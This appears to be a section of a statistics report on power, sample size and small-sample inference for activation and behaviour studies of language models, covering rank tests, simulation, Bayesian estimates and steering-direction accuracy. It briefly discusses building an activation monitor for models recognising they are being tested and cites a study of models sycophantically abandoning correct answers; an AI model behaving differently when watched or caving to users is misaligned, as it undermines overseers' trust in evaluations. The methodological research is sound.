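*Power and sample size determinations for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test* (Shieh, Jan and Randles, 2007) replaces Noether's assumption with the actual variance of the rank sum when the effect is real. Calculating this "exact variance" requires assuming a distribution for the differences. The table shows results from this method for a two-sided test on normally distributed differences, alongside results from Noether's formulas and the t-test.

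| δ | p | p′ | Sign test, Noether | Signed-rank, Noether | Signed-rank, exact variance | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 142 | 97 | 94 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 54 | 39 | 36 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 24 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 17 | 15 | 11 | 10 |

Noether's formula gives three or four pairs too many in every row. The tables of Shieh and colleagues show the same pattern, with smaller numbers because the tests are one-sided. For normal differences and 80% power, Noether's formula gives 652 pairs at δ = 0.1, and their formula gives 649. At δ = 1, the numbers are 12 and 9. Three extra pairs don't matter in a study of 650, but they add a third to a study of nine. When Shieh and colleagues simulated the nine-pair study, its power was 85%, while Noether's formula predicted 71%.

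Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018) make a similar correction for separate groups in *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test*. They warn that Noether's shortcut can make a study too small or too large, because the variance under the alternative can be larger or smaller than the null variance.

The formulas also don't account for exact p-values coming in steps. With five pairs and δ = 0.8, Noether's approximation gives a power of 30%, but the true power is zero because a two-sided signed-rank test on five pairs can't produce a p-value as low as 0.05. With six pairs, the approximation gives 35%, and the true power is 0.788⁶ = 24%.

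Because of these steps, adding a pair can reduce power. For the sign test at δ = 0.8, the exact power is 80% with 23 pairs, 77% with 24 and 86% with 25. With 23 or 24 pairs, the result is significant only if at most six differences have the less common sign, and the 24th pair adds another chance to exceed that limit. With 25 pairs, the limit rises to seven.

The two errors work in opposite directions, so the sign of the total error is hard to guess. Mollan and colleagues compared Noether's approximation with simulations of the Mann–Whitney test on normal data. With six observations per group, the approximation overestimates power at p = 0.8 (44% against 40% in simulation) and underestimates it at p = 0.9 (67% against 75%). The exact-variance method handles strong effects well, but it still relies on a normal approximation, so even the 16 pairs in the table need checking.

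### Simulating the planned experiment

A simulation avoids these approximations. The researcher generates artificial data with a known effect, runs the planned test, and counts how often it rejects. For a study of paired conversations with several turns each, the steps are:

1. Choose the number of pairs N, the number of turns m, the mean difference to detect, the significance level and the exact test.
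2. For each pair, draw an underlying difference from a distribution centred on the chosen mean. Its variance is the variance between pairs.
3. For each turn in the pair, add random noise with the variance within pairs. If neighbouring turns tend to be alike, draw correlated noise.
4. Reduce each pair to one number exactly as the real analysis will, including any rounding or exclusions.
5. Run the planned test on the N numbers and record whether it rejects.
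6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 S times, for example 10,000. The estimated power P is the share of simulated datasets in which the test rejects, and its standard error is √(P(1 − P)/S).
7. Repeat with the mean difference set to zero and check that the rejection rate is no higher than the significance level, apart from simulation error.
8. Change N until the power is high enough, then try other plausible distributions and variances.

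Mollan and colleagues note that the standard error in step 6 is at most 0.005 with 10,000 datasets and 0.0016 with 100,000. With only 1,000 datasets and a true power of 80%, estimates would commonly fall between 77.5% and 82.5%.

These simulations need little computation. Without ties or zeros, the signed-rank test's rejection threshold depends only on N, so the program can compute it once for each N and reuse it. The sign-flip test on the mean needs only a random sample of the sign flips for each simulated dataset.

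Steps 2 and 3 use separate variances so that the simulation does not count extra turns as extra pairs. Suppose the turn-level differences have a mean of 0.6, a total variance of 1 and, as in the earlier example, an intraclass correlation of 0.5. With ten turns per conversation, the pair averages have a variance of 0.55, so δ is 0.6/√0.55 = 0.81 and Noether's formula gives 19 pairs. The formula would give 29 pairs with one turn per conversation and 18 with infinitely many.

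A rank test can need fewer pairs when the differences are heavy-tailed. In the one-sided tables of Shieh and colleagues, at δ = 0.2 the signed-rank test needs 164 pairs for normal differences but only 109 for the heavy-tailed Laplace distribution. The advantage nearly disappears for strong effects, with 12 and 11 pairs needed at δ = 0.8.

Skew matters more, because δ no longer determines p or p′. Suppose the differences follow an exponential distribution, with most values bunched at the low end and a long tail of high ones, shifted so that δ is still 0.5. Then p is 0.61 and p′ is 0.74, so Noether's formulas give 173 pairs for the sign test and 48 for the signed-rank test. If the long tail points the other way, with the same mean and standard deviation, the numbers fall to 26 and 29.

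Step 7 can also show how badly skew affects the signed-rank test when it is used as a test of the mean. If the differences have the first of these skewed shapes but a mean of zero, p′ is 0.41 rather than 0.5, and a test on about 300 pairs would reject the null hypothesis roughly 80% of the time.

For the Mann–Whitney test, stating the effect as a probability avoids much of this sensitivity to the distribution's shape. With 15 observations per group and p = 0.8, Mollan and colleagues found a power of 85% for normal data, 86% for exponential data and 85% for Laplace data. But with six observations per group, power fell as the spreads became more unequal.

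### What five runs can detect

Card and colleagues warned in 2020 that underpowered experiments were common in natural-language processing research. More recent audits of language models often have the same problem. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines studies that ask a model the same question several times and count the brands it recommends. Several published studies of this kind used five runs per prompt.

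Żatuchin simulated the simplest such comparison, one model answering one prompt under two conditions, with 20,000 datasets for each setting. The effect measure is Cliff's delta, another name for the rank-biserial correlation for separate groups. A delta of 0.474, which is large by convention, corresponds to p = 0.737, or a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations if the data are normal.

With five runs per condition, the Mann–Whitney test detected this large effect only 15% to 19% of the time. With ten runs, power was between 43% and 63%, and reaching 80% power required 15 to 25 runs. Noether's approximation gives about 25% power for five runs. This is too high, probably because exact p-values can take only certain values and many brand counts are tied.

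Most of these simulations used brand counts at levels fitted to earlier studies, so they show what a typical design could detect, not the power of any particular published comparison. Żatuchin also repeatedly drew small samples from 100 real rounds of a political questionnaire given to ChatGPT. Median power for large effects in these samples was 43% with five runs and reached 80% with ten. It was probably higher than in the simulations because "large" included every effect above 0.474, some of them much stronger. Żatuchin works for a company that sells a product based on the method, and in the current version of the paper he withdraws several results from the first version that turned out to come from synthetic data. The low power at five runs is still easy to believe, since anyone can check it with a short simulation.

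Five runs can be enough to tell different questions apart. Across 250 questions, the average of five runs had a reliability of 0.96, meaning that it distinguished almost perfectly between questions that produce many brand names and those that produce few. But these questions differ a lot from one another, while two versions of the same question may differ only slightly. High reliability in a pilot is therefore weak evidence of enough power to compare two conditions.

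More runs do not help if they do not sample what the claim is about. One of Żatuchin's comparisons had 20 answers about gifts for men and 20 about gifts for women, but each group covered only two relationships, such as husband and boyfriend. An exact test that treats the relationship as the unit cannot give a p-value below 1/3, however many times the model answers. A simulation that draws new relationships in step 2 and runs this test would have shown the problem before any data were collected.

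### Choosing the effect to plan for

Every calculation so far depends on an assumed effect, and the required number of pairs is sensitive to it. Lowering δ from 0.8 to 0.5 more than doubles that number.

The assumed effect should be the smallest one that would matter. The study will have more power than planned if the real effect is larger, and missing a smaller effect would matter little.

A small pilot estimates δ poorly. The 12 pairs in the running example gave δ = 0.6, which would call for 24 pairs in a t-test. But the confidence interval for the mean ran from −0.04 to 1.24, with a standard deviation of 1.0. An effect near the upper end would need about eight pairs, while an effect of 0.2 would need about 200. If the true δ is 0.4, the 24-pair study has about 47% power instead of 80%. Researchers also tend to follow up pilots that look promising, so the estimates they plan from are too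 high on average.

Choosing the smallest effect that matters takes judgement, but researchers can express it in whatever terms they find easiest to reason about. Mollan and colleagues describe a planned HIV study with 15 people per group and almost no earlier data. They suppose the investigators would care about an effect if a person given the placebo had at least an 80% chance of scoring higher than a person given the treatment. This gives p = 0.8 without requiring a standard deviation, and they estimate the power at 85% by simulation.

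Happ and colleagues start from existing data on the comparison group and change them by the amount that an expert considers relevant. In their example, the data are seizure counts from 28 epilepsy patients who took a placebo in an earlier trial. They halve every count and round down, then use the original and altered counts as the two distributions in the sample-size calculation. Subtracting a fixed number would make no sense, because two fewer seizures is a great improvement for someone who has three and a minor one for someone who has 20.

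The same approach works for activations. Suppose a researcher wants to use a projection to flag conversations in which the model has recognised a test. A monitor that ranks such a conversation above an ordinary one only 60% of the time would be little use, and the researcher might set the minimum at 90%. For normal scores, p = 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 1.8 standard deviations, and Noether's formula gives nine conversations per group. A researcher who only wants to know whether mentioning an evaluator changes the activations at all has to plan for a much weaker effect. One reasonable benchmark is a fraction of the shift caused by a blunt change, such as telling the model outright that it is being tested.

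A pilot is still useful for estimating the other inputs, such as the variances between and within conversations, the shape of the distribution and the share of conversations that will need excluding. These estimates are also noisy, so the simulation should cover a range of values.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used simulation to plan the sample size for *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, which compared how well people and a language model could rewrite true statements to seem false to a classifier, and false ones to seem true. Their pilot had 386 rewriting attempts, far more than most activation studies can collect. They fitted a mixed model to the pilot data, simulated 1,000 datasets for each candidate sample size, and checked that the false-positive rate was close to 5% when the effect was zero.

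With the effect estimated from the pilot, 456 attempts gave 93% power. The simulation was repeated with the effect reduced to 75%, 50% and 25% of that estimate, in case the pilot had exaggerated it. Reaching 80% power took 608 attempts at 75% and 1,216 at 50%. At 25%, none of the sample sizes tried was enough. The target was set at 650 attempts, and 660 were collected.

The researchers expected to exclude about 10% of the attempts but excluded 24%, because some participants failed attention checks, some rewritten statements were too short, and others strayed from the original meaning. This left 501 attempts, fewer than the 608 needed to detect an effect 75% as large as the pilot estimate. The effect was strong enough that the shortfall did no harm. A study that needs 16 pairs has less room for such losses, and would have to start with 21 or 22 at the same exclusion rate.

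## When the number of conversations cannot be increased

With only eight matched scenarios and no way to write more, a researcher cannot choose N to suit the effect, but can calculate the smallest effect that eight pairs would detect 80% of the time. If that effect is larger than any plausible one, the test has little point, and it is better to know that before recording any activations.

### The smallest detectable effect

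For normal pair differences, a t-test at the two-sided 0.05 level has 80% power with about 7.85/δ² + 1.92 pairs. The 1.92 allows for having to estimate the standard deviation from the same data. Because the signed-rank test is slightly less efficient, 0.955N takes the place of N. Solving for δ gives

δ = √[7.85 / (0.955N − 1.92)]

| Pairs | Smallest δ with 80% power | Share of pairs with a positive difference at that δ | Half-width of the 95% t-interval, in standard deviations |
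|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.17 | 88% | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 75% | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.54 | 71% | 0.37 |

The running example had 12 pairs and an observed δ of 0.6, well below the 0.91 that 12 pairs can reliably detect.

At six pairs, the formula gives δ = 1.44, which is much too low. The signed-rank test then rejects only if all six differences have the same sign, which happens about 62% of the time at that δ. For 80% power, each difference must be positive with probability 0.8^(1/6) = 0.963, so δ has to be about 1.8. The formula's value is still slightly too low at eight pairs, where an exact calculation for normal differences gives 75% power at δ = 1.17 and 80% at δ = 1.25.

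### Getting more out of the same conversations

The required number of pairs is roughly proportional to 1/δ², so halving the variance of the pair differences helps about as much as doubling the number of pairs. Closer matching can reduce this variance by raising the correlation between the two scores in a pair. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 helps as much as having 2.5 times as many pairs.

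Averaging several sampled replies to each prompt also helps. Żatuchin suggests setting the number of repeats at four times the ratio of the variance within units to the variance between them. If the two variances are equal, that means four replies per prompt, which raises δ by 26% compared with one reply. Further replies would add at most another 12%.

A less noisy outcome is useful only if it still measures what the researcher intends to measure. For example, a researcher might replace a few human ratings of the model's behaviour with a second language model's ratings of every reply. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that tests on such raw ratings give too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when the judging model agrees almost perfectly with human raters.

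A one-sided test lowers the smallest detectable effect with 12 pairs from 0.91 to about 0.78. To justify it, the researcher has to predict the sign in advance and also treat a strong effect in the opposite direction as no effect. A researcher who would publish the opposite result as a surprise is running a two-sided test at the 0.10 level.

Naming a single primary outcome can matter more than any of these. If a researcher with eight pairs tests five outcomes, each at the Bonferroni level of 0.01, each test can reject only if all eight differences have the same sign, and the smallest detectable effect rises from 1.25 to 1.92.

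### Exaggerated and wrong-sign estimates

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. Suppose the true standardised effect is 0.35 and the study has eight pairs. If the standard deviation is 1 and known, the standard error is 1/√8 = 0.354, and the observed mean must be at least 1.96 × 0.354 = 0.69 from zero to be significant, which is about twice the true effect. The study has about 17% power, and the estimates that reach significance have an average size of 0.88, or 2.5 times the true effect.

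Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. If λ is the true effect divided by its standard error, then

power = Φ(λ − 1.96) + Φ(−λ − 1.96)

The second term is the probability of a significant result in the wrong direction, so dividing it by the power gives the sign error rate. With eight pairs, the same normal approximation gives:

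| True δ | λ | Power | Wrong sign, if significant | Exaggeration, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.8 | 80% | almost never | 1.1 |
| 0.71 | 2.0 | 52% | almost never | 1.4 |
| 0.35 | 1.0 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 0.18 | 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 6% | 21% | 8.3 |

*Intro To retrodesign* documents free software for these calculations. The calculations slightly overstate power because they treat the standard deviation as known, while a real study has to estimate it. At δ = 0.35, a t-test on eight pairs has only about 14% power.

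Gelman and Carlin discuss a psychology study that reported a 17-percentage-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). Opinion polls suggested that even 2 points would be at the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have had 6% power, and a significant estimate would have had the wrong sign 24% of the time and exaggerated the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average. A significant result from a low-powered study is therefore not especially impressive, although researchers often think it is.

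The assumed effect has to come from outside the study, because power calculated from the study's own estimate, such as the 47% for the running example, only restates the p-value. The statistician Stephen Senn argued that power is irrelevant once a study is complete. *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis* (2017) disputes this. Senn is correct about how to read a particular interval, but a calculation that uses an outside effect is still useful for deciding how far to trust a significant estimate from a small study.

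Gelman and Carlin also object to planning a study around the smallest effect that would matter, because that effect may be larger than any plausible one. Suppose a researcher cares only about effects of at least 0.9, but similar changes to a prompt have shifted the score by about 0.3. Twelve pairs seem sufficient, but if the true effect is 0.3, a t-test has about 16% power, and any significant estimate will be at least twice the true effect. The smallest effect that matters is still the one to plan for, but the researcher should also check what the study would produce under a realistic effect.

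Lakens et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that exaggeration ratios and sign error rates help little with planning or interpretation. They prefer to report the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could have been significant, or to correct the estimate for selection. The critical effect size requires no guess about the true effect. For a t-test, it is given in the last column of the first table in this section, and is 0.84 with eight pairs and 0.64 with 12. *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) recommends reporting the lower confidence bound instead of the significant estimate. Even Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin*, would not typically use exaggeration ratios or sign error rates in his own work, because he prefers not to summarise results by significance.

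The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. Without that selection, the mean of eight pairs is correct on average. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by committing to publish the estimate and its interval regardless of the p-value, but people reading a literature that favours significant results will still tend to see exaggerated estimates.

### Reading a null result

Suppose eight pairs have a mean difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval runs from −0.74 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with a substantial effect in either direction. The p-value of 0.79 therefore does not show that the condition has no effect.

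To claim that an effect is negligible, the researcher must first define "negligible", for instance as less than half a standard deviation in either direction. In an equivalence test at the 0.05 level, the researcher then concludes that the effect is negligible if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside those limits. With 12 pairs the interval extends 0.52 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, so the test can't succeed even if the observed mean is exactly zero. The test needs about 36 pairs for an 80% chance of success when the true effect is zero.

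Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, attribute a null result to low power rather than to equivalence between the conditions. They divided the layers of each of eight models into three segments, added noise to each segment, and measured how much the models' writing changed. As a control, they repeated the experiment with 20 random placements of the segment boundaries. Permutation tests comparing the real boundaries with the random ones gave p = 1.00 in all eight models.

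They are right not to conclude that the boundaries are equivalent, but low power alone cannot explain these p-values. In Qwen1.5-14B, the real boundaries changed the writing by 1.68 standard deviations more than the average random placement. If p were the share of random results at least as large as the real one, a value of 1.00 would require all 20 random results to be at least that large, which is impossible because their average is smaller. Counting the random results that are smaller instead cannot explain the p-value for Llama-2-13B, where the real boundaries scored below the random average, and a two-sided count cannot explain the one for Qwen1.5-14B. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the calculation or a heavy correction for multiple tests. Using at least 50 random placements, as they propose, would estimate each p-value more precisely but would not make a model's result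 differ more from the random ones.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) handles a null result from six models better. The models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and a user then contradicted them. Jittham suspected a ceiling effect, in which a model that already calls nearly every review genuine has little room to be swayed. The correlation between the share of reviews a model first called genuine and how often it abandoned a correct answer was −0.16 (p = 0.77). In the appendix, Jittham calls this inconclusive and notes that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models.

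The standard approximate 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.86 to 0.75, which rules out very little. With six models, a correlation has to be at least 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The estimate also depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.1, which called 92.5% of the reviews genuine. Among the other five, the correlation is +0.54. The main text's description of the result as "suggestive support" for a ceiling effect is therefore too strong.

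### Adding conversations after a first look

Sometimes the limit on N is flexible, and a researcher who gets p = 0.08 from eight pairs writes eight more. Testing the first eight pairs at the 0.05 level and then, if the result is not significant, testing all 16 at the same level gives two chances of a false positive. For an approximately normal statistic, this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8.3%. With five tests at equally spaced sample sizes, the rate reaches about 14%.

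A simple two-stage rule keeps the rate at or below 5%:

1. Before collecting data, fix both sample sizes, say 8 and 16 pairs, and divide the significance level of 0.05 into 0.01 for the first test and 0.04 for the second.
2. Test the first eight pairs. If p is at most 0.01, reject the null hypothesis and stop. With an exact test on eight pairs, this happens only if all eight signs agree.
3. Otherwise, collect the other eight pairs, however unpromising the first eight look. Test all 16 together and reject if p is at most 0.04.

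If each test is valid by itself, the probability of a false rejection is at most 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whatever the distribution of the data. Using 0.04 instead of 0.05 in the final test requires about 7% more pairs.

This rule does not allow the researcher to choose the second sample size after seeing the first result. To allow that, the researcher can test the new pairs separately and multiply the two p-values. If both tests are one-sided in the same predicted direction, rejecting the null hypothesis when the product is at most 0.0087 keeps the false-positive rate at 5%. For example, p-values of 0.08 and 0.10 have a product of 0.008, which is just below this threshold.

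The researcher can also look at the absolute sizes of the pair differences without affecting the false-positive rate of a sign-flip or signed-rank test. Under the null hypothesis, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever its size, so the researcher cannot use the sizes to predict the test's result. A script that hides the signs lets the researcher check how noisy the scores are and choose the final N accordingly.

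Even when the test is valid, a study that stops after eight pairs because the result was strong enough will tend to overestimate the effect, for the same reason that selecting significant results does.

### Bayesian estimation

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which effect sizes are plausible before the data arrive, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. Suppose the prior is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. If the observed mean is m and its standard error is s, then

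posterior mean = m × τ²/(τ² + s²)

With only a few pairs, s is large and the prior pulls the estimate strongly towards zero. The table applies three priors to the running example, where m is 0.6, s is 0.29 and the standard deviation of 1 is treated as known.

| τ | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Probability that the effect is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | −0.10 to 0.72 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.04 to 0.94 | 96% |
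| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.01 to 1.10 | 98% |

The best argument for this approach at small N is that it counteracts exaggerated estimates. In the eight-pair example, the significant estimates averaged 0.88 when the true effect was 0.35. A prior with τ = 0.35 would reduce an estimate of 0.88 to 0.44. The posterior also gives the probability that the effect is positive, which many people wrongly think a p-value gives.

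However, these answers depend on the prior. Changing τ from 0.3 to 1.0 nearly doubles the estimate and moves the interval's lower limit above zero. With 48 pairs and the same mean, the same change in τ would raise the estimate only from 0.49 to 0.59. Researchers with a dozen pairs should therefore choose the prior before seeing the scores, base it on the effects of similar prompt changes on the same score, and show the results under at least one wider and one narrower prior.

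Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues support Bayesian intervals for right-or-wrong scores, where normal approximations can fail badly. If all eight pair differences are positive, the normal approximation gives a zero-width interval for the share of positive differences. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from 66% to 99.7%, and the exact non-Bayesian interval starts at 63%. Part of their main result was guaranteed, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior. The Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian method, did about as well for a single model on independent questions.

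More elaborate Bayesian models do not remove the limits of a small sample. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) applies Bayesian inference to tests of 20 questions and reports that uncertainty grew disproportionately with ten or fewer questions. Repeatedly checking the results as data come in can also still raise the false-positive rate in a Bayesian analysis. With a very wide prior, stopping as soon as the probability of a positive effect rises above 97.5% or falls below 2.5% is almost the same as repeating an unadjusted two-sided test.

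### When to report a description only

Arawjo's software does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 observations. Arawjo says this cutoff is loosely based on simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing power. It is a sensible default for software that chooses a method automatically, but a sign-flip test on eight independent pairs is still valid if its assumptions hold.

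It is better to describe the data than to test it when a test cannot answer the question. This happens when there are five or fewer pairs and the question is two-sided, or when the smallest detectable effect is far larger than any plausible one. It also happens when the researcher chose the layer or the score after seeing which one separated the conditions and has no new conversations to test it on.

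Such a report should show the score for every pair, give the median and range, and explain how the researcher chose the scenarios. It should leave out p-values and phrases such as "a trend towards significance". It can still support a claim that something is possible, because one conversation in which a model clearly recognises a test shows that the model can do so. But 12 independent conversations without the behaviour are weak evidence that it is rare, because the exact 95% interval for its frequency still runs up to 26%.

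## Estimating a direction from few prompt pairs

If no earlier project supplies a direction, a researcher can still use the average of the 12 pair differences. How closely this average aligns with the true difference depends on how noisy the pair differences are compared with the effect. The number of coordinates affects the alignment only by adding noise.

### How the accuracy depends on noise

Let μ be the true mean difference and Σ the covariance matrix of the pair differences. The expected squared error of the estimated mean, given earlier as the sum of the coordinate variances divided by N, can then be written tr(Σ)/N, where tr(Σ) is the trace of Σ. When the noise has many directions to point in, the error is nearly perpendicular to μ. The true difference and the error then form two sides of a right triangle whose longest side is the estimate, and the cosine between the estimate and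 the truth is about

1/√(1 + R/N), where R = tr(Σ)/|μ|²

R compares the total noise in one pair with the squared length of the true difference.

| R | Cosine with 12 pairs | Cosine with 50 pairs | Cosine with 100 pairs | Pairs needed for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 11 |
| 24 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 103 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 427 |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.30 | about 4,400 |

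The first and last rows are the two examples from the start of the report, with a true difference of length 2 and noise in either 10 or 4,096 coordinates.

A researcher can estimate R from the pairs. The average dot product between different pair differences, the statistic T from the whole-vector test, estimates |μ|². The average squared length of a pair difference estimates |μ|² + tr(Σ). Suppose these averages are 4 and 100. Then tr(Σ) is about 96, R is about 24, and 12 pairs give a cosine of about 0.58. The typical cosine between two pair differences in this example is only 0.04, yet averaging a hundred of them recovers the direction well.

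With 12 pairs, this estimate of R is rough. If T is near zero or negative, the pairs contain no usable evidence about the direction.

### How fast real directions settle

Braun measured how the estimated direction converges as prompt pairs are added, using Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096. Each of the 36 datasets contains questions about an assistant's behaviour or personality, and the two prompts in a pair give opposite answers to the same question. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference direction at layer 13 from 500 pairs, then compared it with directions computed from smaller random subsets, drawing 25 subsets of each size. In most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

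These cosines overstate the accuracy because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the two vectors share some of their noise. Even if the two conditions did not differ at all, a subset of 100 would have a cosine of about √(100/500) = 0.45 with the reference. For a subset of n pairs, the expected cosine with the reference is

√[(1 + R/500) / (1 + R/n)]

A cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs therefore corresponds to R = 31 and a cosine of 0.87 with the true direction. A cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to R = 24 and a cosine of 0.93 with the true direction.

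Extrapolating to 12 pairs gives a cosine of about 0.6 if we treat the reference as the truth, and 0.53 to 0.58 after correcting for the overlap. A typical dataset may have a slightly higher cosine, because we extrapolated from thresholds that most of the datasets passed. A cosine of 0.6 means an angle of about 53 degrees. This is a poor estimate but far better than chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

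Braun also found that directions tended to settle faster in datasets for behaviours that were easier to steer, meaning that adding the direction to the model's activations changed its answers more reliably. Both results plausibly have the same cause, which is that the pair differences point the same way and so have a small R.

Elozeiri and colleagues re-estimated their Arabic-dialect directions from 1,000 to 12,000 sentence pairs and judged them stable by 4,000 at the layers they used. Fewer may be enough. With R = 24, even 1,000 pairs would give a cosine of 0.99, and they tested no smaller sets, so their results don't show what happens with a few dozen. The largest set for each city was the whole corpus, so the smaller sets overlapped with it, as in Braun's study. For two of the six cities, the corpus had only 2,000 pairs, half the number at which the other directions settled.

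Concept activation vectors come from training a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of these vectors falls as 1/N for several kinds of classifier and for the difference in means. Their experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data were consistent with this.

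However, their N counts only the random examples. The number of concept examples stays fixed because they are harder to collect, and a widely used image dataset has about 50 per concept. If both groups have the same variance, the squared error of the difference in means between n concept examples and N random ones is proportional to 1/n + 1/N. With 50 concept examples, increasing the number of random examples from 50 to a million, or any larger number, reduces the squared error by at most half.

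### What an imprecise direction costs

When a researcher projects new pairs onto an estimated direction, the mean score is the length of the true difference multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, δ is reduced by the same factor. With R = 24 and 12 training pairs, δ would be 58% of its value along the true direction, and a test for a weak effect would need about three times as many new pairs.

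The loss can be much larger when the noise differs between axes. Suppose δ is 2 along the true direction and the estimate has a cosine of 0.58 with it, but the error lies along an axis where the standard deviation of the pair differences is five times that along the true direction. The standard deviation of the scores rises from 1 to √(0.58² + 0.66 × 25) = 4.1, and δ falls to 0.28. Errors tend to lie along such axes because the mean is least precise where the pair differences vary most.

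The estimated mean is also too long. Its expected squared length is |μ|² + tr(Σ)/N, so with R = 24 and 12 pairs the estimate is about √3 ≈ 1.7 times the true length. A researcher who steers with the raw mean will apply a larger change than intended, and most of that change will be noise. Scaling the vector to a fixed length removes the excess length but does not improve the direction.

### Covariances and principal components

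One remedy for unequal noise is whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening requires inverting the covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries in 4,096 dimensions. As with Hotelling's T², 12 pairs are too few for the sample covariance matrix to have an inverse.

The sample matrix also greatly overstates the variance in the directions where its estimate is not zero. If every coordinate has a true variance of 1, the variance estimated from 12 pairs is about 372 in each of 11 directions and zero in the other 4,085. Any method that uses these estimates without correction will treat those 4,085 directions as free of noise.

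Ledoit and Wolf proposed a solution in 2004, which is to mix the sample covariance matrix S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ* = (1 − λ)S + λmI

where m is the average variance per coordinate and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method estimates from the data. The result always has an inverse if λ is above zero. With a dozen pairs and noise spread over many coordinates, λ will be close to 1, and the whitened direction will be almost the same as the plain mean difference. To gain much from whitening, the researcher should estimate Σ* from a larger set of unlabelled conversations, which do not need matching or any particular behaviour.

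Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix of the activations, a step that can easily mislead. Braun had 500 activations of each kind in 4,096 dimensions, so the matrix had no inverse and the software must have used a substitute. With fewer activations than dimensions, complete separation is to be expected however the activations are labelled, and Braun's two kinds did separate completely, even in a dataset whose behaviour was hard to steer. Braun also found no significant correlation across datasets between separation along this direction and separation along the mean difference. Braun attributed this to the complex shape of the clusters, but overfitting is at least as likely an explanation.

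Principal components are the directions along which the data vary most, in decreasing order of variance. Twelve samples vary around their mean in 11 dimensions, so if the data are pure noise, equally strong in every direction, each component explains about 1/11 = 9% of the variance. A plot of the first three components would then show 27% to 30% of it.

Suppose one real axis has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 4,095 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1. The first principal component from 12 samples would have a cosine of only about 0.46 with that axis. It would appear to explain 11% of the variance, although the real axis holds only 2.4%, and a component of pure noise would appear to explain almost as much. The concentrated variance that Lu and colleagues found is not an artefact of this kind, because they had several hundred role averages, and noise of equal variance in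 every dimension would have needed far more than 19 components to explain 70% of the variance.

Even with unlimited data, the first principal component of the pair differences may be the wrong direction to estimate. Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, of all vectors that could be added to every negative activation, the mean difference gives the smallest average squared distance to the positive partners. The first component is the direction in which the pair differences vary most, which can be almost perpendicular to the shift between conditions. If every pair had exactly the same difference, a single pair would give the mean difference perfectly, but the first component would be undefined because the differences would not vary.

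They also compared steering vectors on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, and the mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven. On questions about refusal, it scored 90%, compared with 64% for the first component of the differences and 80% for a trained classifier. The theorem is about distance between activations, so these results are separate evidence that the mean difference also works for changing behaviour.

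### Checking stability with the pairs at hand

A split-half check estimates accuracy without a larger reference set. The researcher divides the pairs into two halves, computes a direction from each, and takes the cosine c between them. Because the halves share no pairs, their noise is independent. If the halves represent the same population, a direction from all the pairs should have a cosine with the true one of about

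√[2c/(1 + c)]

With R = 24 and 12 pairs, the expected cosine between the two directions, each estimated from six pairs, is 0.2. The formula converts this to 0.58, which matches the table. A single split is unreliable at this size, but there are only 462 ways to split 12 pairs into equal halves, so a computer can quickly average the cosine over all of them.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a split-half cosine of 0.82, which implies an accuracy of about 0.95 for a direction estimated from all the items. Removing each half's direction from the model's activations cut the number of responses showing the unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 to 9 in one split and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 such responses, respectively.

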